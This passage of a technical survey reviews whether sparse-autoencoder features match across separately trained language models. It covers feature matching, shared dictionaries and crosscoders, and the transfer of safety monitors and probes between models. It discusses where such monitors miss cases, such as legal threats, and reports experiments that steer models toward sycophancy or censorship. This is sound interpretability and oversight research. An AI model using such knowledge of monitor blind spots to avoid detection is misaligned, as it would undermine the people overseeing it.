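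Language models are connected through overlapping training text and each other's outputs. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that newer models learn from text that older ones wrote, sometimes by design and sometimes because it is hard to filter out. Some models also start from another model's weights, which is the closest thing to descent. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers' preferences and the available hardware also push model designs in the same direction.

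*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) calls four language models independent but also stresses that all four draw on the same web. That is fine for its purpose, which is to find biases that come from the web, but agreement among the four models does not amount to four separate confirmations. The 91 pairs formed from Usama and Chang's 14 models are not independent either, because each model appears in 13 pairs and nine of the models come from three families.

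Shared training data also gives a second explanation for the trend behind the Platonic hypothesis. Newer models tend to be better. If they are also more alike, this could be because they are approaching the truth about the world, or because their developers increasingly use the same text, the same methods and each other's outputs. Jalouzot and colleagues' finding about release dates fits both explanations. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling cannot separate them either, because it removes only similarity due to chance, and similarity from shared data and methods is not due to chance.

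Choosing one model from each developer would help, but less than one might expect, because two companies' models may be similar if both learned from a third company's outputs. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) makes the same point about languages, where similarity is a matter of degree and a sample with one language per family can still have little variety.

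Researchers can estimate such relationships from what models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method borrowed from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. The method works less well on chat models, because their first four characters are often a stock opening. Still, a rough family tree would let researchers check whether two models are more alike than their relationship predicts.

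Researchers can also develop AI models in isolation from one another, which linguists cannot do with languages. The single-language Goldfish models come close to this, although they share a design. If models like these agreed on a feature that their design does not explain, that would be much better evidence for the universality claim than agreement among fifty models trained on the same web pages.

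Transferring a monitor from one model to another may not require the universality claim. If the models in use all have overlapping training data, a feature found in several of them will probably appear in the next one too, whether it reflects the structure of the world or only the shared data. But this reasoning covers only models with similar training histories. A monitor's success on five relatives of Llama counts as roughly one test of whether it will work on a model trained on different text.

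## Matching features between separately trained models

Researchers who compare models using a fixed list of concepts can only find concepts on that list. To avoid choosing the concepts in advance, they can train an SAE on each of two models and look for pairs of features that respond to the same text. This is also the most direct way to test the universality claim, which was first made about image models.

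### The universality claim in 2020

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" in networks that recognise images. Their main examples were units that respond to curves and units that respond where a detailed texture meets a smooth one, both of which they had found in four networks of different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal but suspected that the claim was true.

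If it were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time. Haspelmath also used chemistry to explain what it would take for languages to instantiate shared categories.

Olah and colleagues also warned that units with correlated activations can represent different features. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photos, but a photo of a fur coat would activate only the fur detector.

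The word "analogous" leaves open what two models have to share. There are at least four versions of the claim:

- **Same units.** A neuron in one model has a counterpart among the other model's neurons.
- **Same directions.** A feature in one model has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same text, even if neither is a single neuron.
- **Same relations.** The features have the same arrangement in both models. If "January" is close to "February" and far from "anger" in one, it is in the other too.
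- **Same algorithm.** Both models carry out the same steps, with whatever parts they have.

A model whose space is a rotated copy of another's fails the first version and satisfies the other three. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler division that Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023. Strong universality means that similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they follow the same principles but may implement them very differently.

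### How researchers match features

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Train an SAE on a layer of each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record how active every feature is on every token.
3. For each feature in model A, calculate the correlation between its activity and that of every feature in model B.
4. Pair the feature with the one that has the highest correlation.
5. Discard unconvincing pairs, for example those below a cutoff.
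6. Repeat the comparison with random partners to see what score chance would give.

The correlation between two features with activities a and b is

r = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (σ_a · σ_b)

where ā and b̄ are the average activities and σ_a and σ_b measure how much each one varies. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Features in separately trained models can be matched by correlating their activations on the same text. This works even though the two models' axes do not correspond, because it compares when features are active and ignores their directions. The tokens have to line up, so most studies use models that split text in the same way. A feature may have hundreds of thousands of possible partners, so its highest correlation will be fairly high by chance.

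### One feature or two

Suppose we run 10,000 tokens through two models. Feature A in the first model responds to threats and is active on 100 tokens. The second model has no single feature for threats. Its feature B1 is active on 60 of those tokens, which are threats of violence, and its feature B2 is active on the other 40, which are threats of legal action. To keep the sums simple, every feature has a strength of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The correlation between A and B1 is then

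r = (10,000 × 60 − 100 × 60) / √(100 × 9,900 × 60 × 9,940) ≈ 0.77

and the same calculation for B2 gives 0.63. With a cutoff of 0.7, the procedure pairs A with B1 and reports one universal feature. Nothing in the result reveals that B1 misses 40 of the 100 threats, or that B2 covers them.

If a feature is active on a fraction s of the tokens where feature A is active, and nowhere else, its correlation with A is about √s when both features are rare. So a feature can miss half of A's tokens and still pass a correlation cutoff of 0.7.

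Other reasonable rules give different answers for the same three features:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Start from A, cutoff of 0.7 | A matches B1 |
| Start from B1 and B2, cutoff of 0.7 | B1 matches A, B2 has no counterpart |
| Start from B1 and B2, cutoff of 0.6 | B1 and B2 both match A |
| Start from B1 and B2, discard features that share a partner | no matches |
| Start from either model, cutoff of 0.8 | no matches |
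| Allow sums of features | A matches B1 + B2, with a correlation of 1 |

As with tense on Guaraní nouns, these answers stop contradicting each other once we replace "same" with the rule behind each one. But they are not equally useful. Someone who knows that A makes a good threat monitor needs the last rule before building one from B1, because that monitor would miss every legal threat.

Real dictionaries contain such splits. Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for "United" in a dictionary they trained on four models together. A split may also reflect the size of the dictionary more than any difference between the models. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger SAE can replace one feature with several more specific ones, so B might have two features for threats only because its dictionary is bigger.

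### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba models carry information through the text in a running state that they update at every token, and have no attention heads. The two models split text into tokens in the same way and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features for each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia feature's best partner anywhere in Mamba. They then repeated the search in three other places:

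| Where they looked for partners | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| random features, as many and as sparse as Mamba's | below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| new SAEs trained on the original Pythia | 0.806 |

The last row is the most informative because it compares a model with itself, and the average is still 0.19 short of a perfect 1. Training Pythia again lowers the average by another 0.08, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.04. About 60% of the total shortfall therefore seems to come from the SAEs, and little of it from Mamba's different design. This breakdown is rough, partly because Mamba's extra layers gave each feature twice as many possible partners, which makes a high score slightly easier to get.

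The order was the same for models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the three averages were 0.792, 0.847 and 0.878. Agreement was lower with RWKV, a third kind of design. The average best correlation was 0.61 when matching Pythia's features to RWKV's and 0.49 when matching RWKV's to Pythia's, so the result also depends on the direction of matching.

These averages don't show that simple features match much more closely than complex ones. Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, one Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual works, and its best match, with a correlation well under 0.4, responds to long words related to books, videos and events. Two features may respond to the same theme but respond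 most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not confidently identify any feature that only one of the designs has.

The evidence for shared features is strongest for features that detect specific words, such as "in". These matches are the least surprising, because both models read the same tokens and detecting a word requires little more than that. The evidence is weaker for broad themes, which are much closer to the things safety monitors are meant to detect, such as deception.

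Wang and colleagues also tested two of the other versions of the claim. Single neurons matched poorly, with an average best correlation of 0.291, compared with 0.078 for random ones. To compare algorithms, they studied how the models continue a repeated sequence. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again, "Lovelace" is a good prediction. In a transformer, one attention head adds information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, a second head attends to the position that has "Ada" just before it and copies the name there.

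Mamba has to do this without attention heads. Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its running state with values from a text in which a different word had followed the first "Ada", and measured how far the score of the right answer fell. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it at any other layer lowered the score by not much more than 2. They traced the information back to a component that mixes neighbouring tokens. It combines the two names and writes them into the state, where Mamba can look them up later. Wang and colleagues don't know why it does this one token after "Lovelace" rather than at "Lovelace" itself.

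Someone who knew only the transformer's method would have correctly predicted that Mamba joins each word to the one before it and then looks up the pair, but would have been wrong about which position holds the information. This is quite good evidence for the fourth version of the claim, and it didn't require any parts to be the same.

### Similar arrangements in Gemma and Pythia

Lan and colleagues tested whether features relate to one another in the same way in two models. They first matched features by correlation, then discarded three groups: features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like; pairs whose features had no word in common among the five tokens that activated each most; and features that shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. They then compared how the directions of the remaining features were arranged in the two models.

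Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) both measure how similar two models' features are. SVCCA looks for the combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate best with combinations of the other's, so it can detect similarity even when one model's feature space is stretched or rotated relative to the other's. RSA calculates the distance between each pair of features in each model and checks whether the two sets of distances have the same order.

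For middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. The features therefore have a similar arrangement once we stretch one of the spaces, but the distances between them agree only weakly. Transfer maps are more promising than we would expect from the RSA score, because a linear map can also stretch a space.

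Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat because they can match features from unrelated topics, such as months and emotions. A pairing that got only the topic right might also beat them. Lan and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they shuffled partners only within a topic. For 24 emotion features in two small Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83 with the right partners and 0.15 with shuffled ones. Most topics passed this test, but country features failed it in one comparison of two Gemma models, where the scores were 0.39 and 0.17.

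All of these scores describe the features that survived the filters, and filtering can change the scores greatly. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, discarding features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. When Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of pairs survived, and the score was 0.3. The two SAEs differed in size and type, which could explain much of the mismatch, so this result doesn't show that the other 93% of features differ between these closely related models.

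Lan and colleagues also compared two SAEs they trained on the same small Pythia model from different random seeds. The average SVCCA at matching layers was only 0.376, far below the 0.70 between SAEs for two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to short training runs, which used 100 million tokens instead of the 8 billion used for the publicly available SAEs for the same Pythia model.

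### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose compared two Llama 3 8B dictionaries that had 131,000 features each and differed only in their random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features.

Their definition of a shared feature is fairly strict. Both SAEs read the same hidden states, so their feature directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. Paulo and Belrose gave every feature in one SAE its own partner in the other, choosing partners to maximize the average cosine. They did this once for the encoders, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoders, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

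By the same rule, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on that model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was just 0.10.

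The Llama experiment involved only one model, so the difference has to come from the SAEs, and the result is not evidence against the universality claim. If two SAEs for one layer share 30% of their features, the same method would presumably find about 30% for two identical models. A low match rate between models is therefore weak evidence that they differ, unless researchers also compare two SAEs on one model, as Wang and colleagues did.

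Shared random seeds can make features appear to match more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every sparse autoencoder (SAE) in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why an earlier study found matching features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, but the hidden states of the 2B and 9B models have different lengths, so their SAEs cannot have started from identical directions.

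### Stable features and shifting ones

Some features are much more stable than others, which the 30% figure does not show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Matches were much more common than in Llama, but the dictionaries were smaller and the definition of a match was looser, requiring a decoder cosine of only 0.7.

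Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The labels of unstable features often mention word fragments, while those of stable features more often describe phrases or grammatical roles.

The unstable features span nearly the same part of the space in each run, though their individual directions differ. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A feature that seems to be missing from a second SAE may therefore be present as a mixture of several others.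 Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Different training methods can also make SAEs more stable. An older type of SAE uses a penalty to limit feature activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of its features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 89% for the newer type at similar sparsity. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder to its decoder, which made SAEs trained from different seeds more similar on Gemma 2 2B.

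Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should make consistency across runs a priority, and report a score of 0.80 for SAEs of the newer type. Their score is an average similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of features that pass a test, so the two results don't contradict each other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that passes a test like Paulo and Belrose's. The same pair of SAEs can do well on the first measure and badly on the third.

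Stability alone does not show that a dictionary is right, because a method that returned the same fixed list of directions for every model would be perfectly stable. Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence that their stable features in GPT-2 depend on something the model learned. When they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatically written labels could still score well.

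Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical units, because they change with the size of the dictionary and another SAE can break them down into more specific features. If they are right, better training could lead researchers to agree on a dictionary even though it isn't the only correct one. Similarly, linguists agree on how to divide the words of Godoberi, but the language would also allow a different division.

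### Removing a feature and its match

A match would be more useful if it let us predict what happens when we change the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different seeds and matched their features by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature and its match from the model, one at a time. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect.

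The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so a match clearly carries some information about effects. Every pair that passed in these three settings also met a criterion much like Paulo and Belrose's, with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. But in the setting with the lowest share, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this criterion failed.

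Two features can point the same way and still be active in different places or at different strengths. Li combines these differences into a single error,

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activities, and r is the strength of the second feature's activity relative to the first's. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. Predicting that a pair passes when this error is at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs. Li added this check after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on new images and on a second sample of features.

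In the threats example, if A and B1 come from two SAEs on one model and point in exactly the same direction, then c is 1, and both ρ and r are √0.6, or about 0.77. The error is 1 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, because B1 misses 40% of the tokens. The pair fails this test, although it passed a correlation cutoff of 0.7.

However, splits of this kind do not explain most of Li's failed matches. Li also tried replacing a feature with up to eight features from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. In the setting where 1,790 of 2,560 single matches passed, the weighted sums raised the total only to 1,852, so most of the features without a good single match had no good combination either.

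Li compared sparse autoencoders on one model at a time. For two language models with the same vocabulary, the equivalent test would be to remove each matched feature from its own model and check whether the predictions change in the same way. Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues compared the activity and directions of their matched features, but this doesn't establish whether the models use those features in the same way.

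## One feature dictionary trained on several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once, which avoids the need to match separately trained SAEs. Each entry then has a single index across all the models but its own direction in each. Someone who labels entry 500 "nationalities" after studying one model might be able to reuse the label for the others. But the training procedure makes the entries line up, so a common index is not in itself evidence that the models share a feature.

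### Encoding one model and reconstructing all of them

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 entries on three vision models. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third, a vision transformer (ViT), learned to sort images into categories. Each model has its own encoder E and decoder D. A training step works as follows:

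1. Pick one model at random, model i, and encode its hidden states A_i. The result, E_i(A_i), lists how active each entry is.
2. Use every model's decoder to predict that model's hidden states for the same images.
3. Add up the errors, and adjust model i's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

The total is

L = Σ_j ‖A_j − E_i(A_i) · D_j‖

where j runs over all the models, including i. An entry lowers this total most if model i can detect something that also helps to predict the other models' hidden states. The objective therefore favours whatever the models have in common, and Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that it imposes alignment.

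More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three models, though not always on the same parts of the same images. When an entry was active in DINOv2, it was active in both other models only about 27% of the time on average.

A few entries were active almost only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of boxes. This fits DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views of an image. SigLIP had its own entries that responded to both a star shape and the printed word "star".

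These exclusive entries are more informative than the shared ones because the training objective discouraged them. But SigLIP and the ViT might represent perspective through a combination of other entries. Training a probe for converging lines on each of these two models would be a simple check.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with a separate SAE for each model. Only 23% to 38% of the shared entries had a close match in the separate SAEs, and the researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but two SAEs trained on the same model also differ. They would need to train a second separate SAE on each model and compare it with the first to tell whether joint training explains the low match rate.

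### Describing English with Latin cases

Some old schoolbooks gave English nouns the six cases of Latin, so that "to the table" was the dative and "from the table" the ablative. An English phrase can be found for every case. This shows that English has some way to express what the Latin ablative expresses, but not that English has an ablative, since their authors would have filled that slot whatever English grammar was like.

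Similarly, if every model's encoder can detect entry 500 in new text, then every model contains information about whatever entry 500 responds to, but may not have a single feature for it.

In the earlier example, model A has one feature for threats and model B has two, one for threats of violence and one for legal threats. Suppose B's directions, b₁ and b₂, are perpendicular and have length 1, and 60% of threats are violent. A shared dictionary has one entry for threats, with strength 1 whenever it is active. B's encoder can detect both kinds of threat, but its decoder can store only one direction for the entry. The best compromise is 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂.

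| Threat | B's hidden state | Reconstruction | Leftover error | Squared length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violent | b₁ | 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂ | 0.4(b₁ − b₂) | 0.32 |
| legal | b₂ | 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂ | −0.6(b₁ − b₂) | 0.72 |

On average the shared entry loses 0.48 of the squared length, while a dictionary trained on B alone could lose nothing. The errors also point in opposite directions for the two kinds of threat, so a probe trained on the leftover error would separate them perfectly. A badly fitting entry can therefore leave two traces: a worse reconstruction than the model's own dictionary gives, and a leftover error that contains the missing distinction. (A larger dictionary could hide both by adding a second entry for threats, but A would then have two entries for one feature.)

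Researchers can also check the dictionary by adding a model that played no part in building it, and by changing the same entry in each model to see whether the effects agree.

The shared dictionary explained less of the variation in each vision model's hidden states than the model's own SAE did. It explained 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT, compared with about 70% for their own SAEs. The gap was smaller for DINOv2, at 77% compared with about 80%.

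### Adapters into a common space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, published in August, translate hidden states into a common space before training any dictionary. Each model gets a linear encoder into a space of 3,072 dimensions and a linear decoder back out, with a small network on each side that all the models share. They trained these parts on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. Training had three aims:

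- each model's hidden state should survive the trip into the common space and back;
- it should also predict the other models' hidden states for the same text;
- in the common space, the same text in two models should be closer together than different texts.

They then trained a single SAE on the common space, with 32,768 entries, of which 32 are active at a time. To compare two models, they gave both the same text and calculated the Jaccard index of the two active sets S and T,

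J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

which is the number of entries in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 32 share 24 entries, there are 40 different entries between them, so J is 24/40, or 0.6. The average for each pair of models was between 0.591 and 0.614, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. The random sets are an easy baseline, because some entries are active on many texts. Comparing the active sets for different texts would be fairer.

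Kim and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train the SAE. They fitted only an encoder and decoder for OLMo and froze everything else. More surprisingly, its overlap with the other four models was 0.602 to 0.613, as high as their overlap with each other.

But OLMo's encoder was fitted so that its output would match the average of the other four models' outputs. Although the SAE hadn't been trained on OLMo, the encoder had learned to map OLMo's hidden states to the kind of input the SAE was trained on. Because the overlap held on new text, OLMo must contain most of the information that the entries need, in a form that a simple map can extract. This doesn't show that OLMo divides up its input in the same way.

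Kim and colleagues had also chosen the models for compatibility. They tested nine candidates by fitting a linear map from each one to Llama and checking whether the map could pick out the right text from 4,096. Four succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, and Kim and colleagues left them out.

The shared SAE was also less accurate than separate ones. Replacing a model's hidden states with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone. The paper reports that the shared SAE keeps 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a separate one. On that scale, zero means erasing the hidden state, which raises the error by 4.5 to 8.7, so even a large difference between two working SAEs looks small.

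### SharedSAE and its controls

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, loses much less. It covers four models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and has 32,768 entries with 128 active at a time. During half of the training, all four models jointly determine which entries are active. Otherwise one model, picked at random, determines them for all four, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's activities also have to reconstruct the other models' hidden states. SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variation in the hidden states on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

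Ognev and colleagues then selected the active entries separately for each model and correlated each entry's activity across models. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with about 0.43 for the best matches between separate SAEs for different models and 0.77 for the best matches between two separate SAEs for the same model. Entries in the shared dictionary therefore agreed across models about as well as the best matches between two separate SAEs for one model.

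The correlation is partly a product of the training, and several controls help show how much. It fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled entries that were used about equally often. It was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which they had not used to train the dictionary.

The most informative control removed the requirement that each model's activities reconstruct the other models. In an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, this lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, and one model's activities could hardly predict another's hidden states. Yet each model's reconstruction of itself barely changed. The hidden states alone therefore did not determine how closely the entries lined up, and the training objective produced some of the agreement. But lining up the entries barely worsened reconstruction, unlike using the single entry for threats in the example above, so the shared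 entries do not seem to fit badly.

Ognev and colleagues also trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. In one test, the three original models determined which 128 entries were active, and the fourth determined only their strengths. Those entries were nearly sufficient for the fourth model, reconstructing its hidden states 94% to 96% as well as its own SAE did.

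This is better evidence than OLMo's overlap because the choice of entries used no information from the new model, and the reconstruction could easily have been poor. A control for individual words would make the evidence stronger, because a dictionary that chose its entries only by the current word might also give a fairly good reconstruction, and it would reveal little about how models represent anything more abstract.

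### Features that only look exclusive

On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE entries each seemed to belong to a single model, but with 100,000 tokens, only 305 of them still did. Most of the others were shared or too rare to classify. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 apparently exclusive entries whose activity correlated poorly across models or could not be compared. Only 24 responded in just one model, and 21 of those were in Gemma.

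Exclusive features matter most in model diffing, where researchers compare two models to find out what changed. The usual tool is the crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a base model and the chat model that developers made from it, a crosscoder computes

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j(base) and h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j(chat)

plus a constant for each model. Entry j has the same activity f_j in both models but a separate direction d_j in each. If its direction in the base model has a length of nearly zero, researchers count it as "chat-only", meaning that chat training seems to have created it.

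The original crosscoder kept the number of active entries low with a penalty proportional to

Σ_j f_j · (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. For a feature of strength c, training minimises (c − x)² + 0.3x, where x is the length of the feature's direction. The minimum is at x = c − 0.15, or at zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.85 and the base direction gets zero, even though the base model also has the feature.

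The second is latent decoupling. Suppose the feature has strength 1 in both models. One shared entry adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are active on the same texts also add 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both entries pointing in the same direction.

To detect both problems, they calculated what multiple of each chat-only entry's chat direction best explained the base model's hidden states, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated separate ratios for the reconstruction and the leftover error to tell the two problems apart. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only entries failed the test.

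To correct this, they drop the penalty and keep only the highest-scoring entries in each batch of text. Nothing then pushes a weak direction to zero, and a split pair uses two places where a shared entry would use one. After this change, most chat-only entries passed the test, including those for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several reasons for refusing a request.

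Even the corrected dictionary missed much of what chat training changed, so a list of differences taken from it alone would be incomplete. Minder and colleagues started from the base model's hidden states, replaced the part the dictionary had captured with its chat version, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over whole responses, and 78% over the first few tokens. They then tried swapping in only the part of the chat model's hidden states that the dictionary had failed to capture, which worked slightly better over whole responses but much worse over the first few tokens.

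### Crosscoders between model families

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Unlike a base model and its chat version, these models do not have a common origin. Here the crosscoder tends to neglect features exclusive to one model, because a dictionary entry that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps only one of them.

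To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some dictionary entries for each model and fixed their directions in the other model at zero. With 5% of the dictionary reserved this way, they found a Qwen entry for the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama entry for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen entry increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature.

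The reserved entries are exclusive by construction, however, and the researchers decide how many there are. On artificial data with known answers, reserving entries recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many, and that seems reasonable if someone checks the features labelled as exclusive.

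The paper's own check was to translate an entry's direction into the other model with a separately fitted linear map, steer both models, and have Claude rate how similar the results were. The reserved entries got the lowest similarity rating more often than the exclusive entries of a standard crosscoder did. This supports the method, but a low rating could also mean that the linear map handles rare features badly. The Qwen entry for party positions is a good candidate for a real difference, but a probe for the same positions in Llama would be a more direct test.

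### Changing the same entry in each model

Ognev and colleagues pushed each model along its own direction for the same entry and listed the 30 tokens whose likelihood rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched entries. This understates the agreement because translations don't count as matches. For example, an entry about rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. Still, a measure of how strongly each entry affects the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, well below the agreement on when the entries are active.

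Ognev and colleagues also tried steering the models with 12 dictionary entries. The entries for rock layers and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Entries that detect month names or the years in citations did not work in any model. They conclude that the models can be steered through shared entries but partly differ in what they compute with them.

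Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether their crosscoder's shared entries could transfer a direction found without it. They computed a direction for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in Llama, and none of the crosscoder's entries was close to it. They then found the shared entries most similar to it and averaged those entries' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. They had not trained the crosscoder to transfer this direction, so the result is some of the best evidence that its shared entries match related features in the two models rather than just giving them the same number.

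### Why an imposed dictionary can be useful

A shared dictionary is a list of comparative concepts, which only have to be useful, much as an English grammar with Latin cases can teach a lot to someone who already knows Latin. SharedSAE is also quick to extend, since fitting a fourth model to it took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Ognev and colleagues also labeled 90 entries separately from each model's examples, and for 88 of them all four models' labels named the same concept. However, they had picked most of those entries partly for their high agreement. In a more representative sample, only about 11% of the automatically written labels were clear enough to rely on, roughly the same as for separate SAEs.

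Kim and colleagues' common space can also be used for other tools, such as probes. They trained probes for nine properties, including refusal and toxicity, on the four original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The bias probe did worse, with 0.853 on OLMo compared with at least 0.956 on each of the original models.

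How much sharing a user needs depends on the task. A monitor for threats needs an entry that is active on all kinds of threats in the new model, even if that model has no single feature for them. For steering, the entry must also have the right effect. In both cases, it is worth training a probe on the new model's reconstruction error. If the probe finds threats that the entry misses, the dictionary has left out information the monitor needs.

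## Moving a truthfulness probe between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Training a shared dictionary takes hidden states from several models at once, but fitting a map between two models is enough to move a single probe. A map is necessary even if the two models' hidden states have the same length. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of detector for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained on, but performed close to chance when applied unchanged to another.

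The most careful comparison so far is Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026). They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested each one for both probing and steering.

### Fitting a map on neutral text

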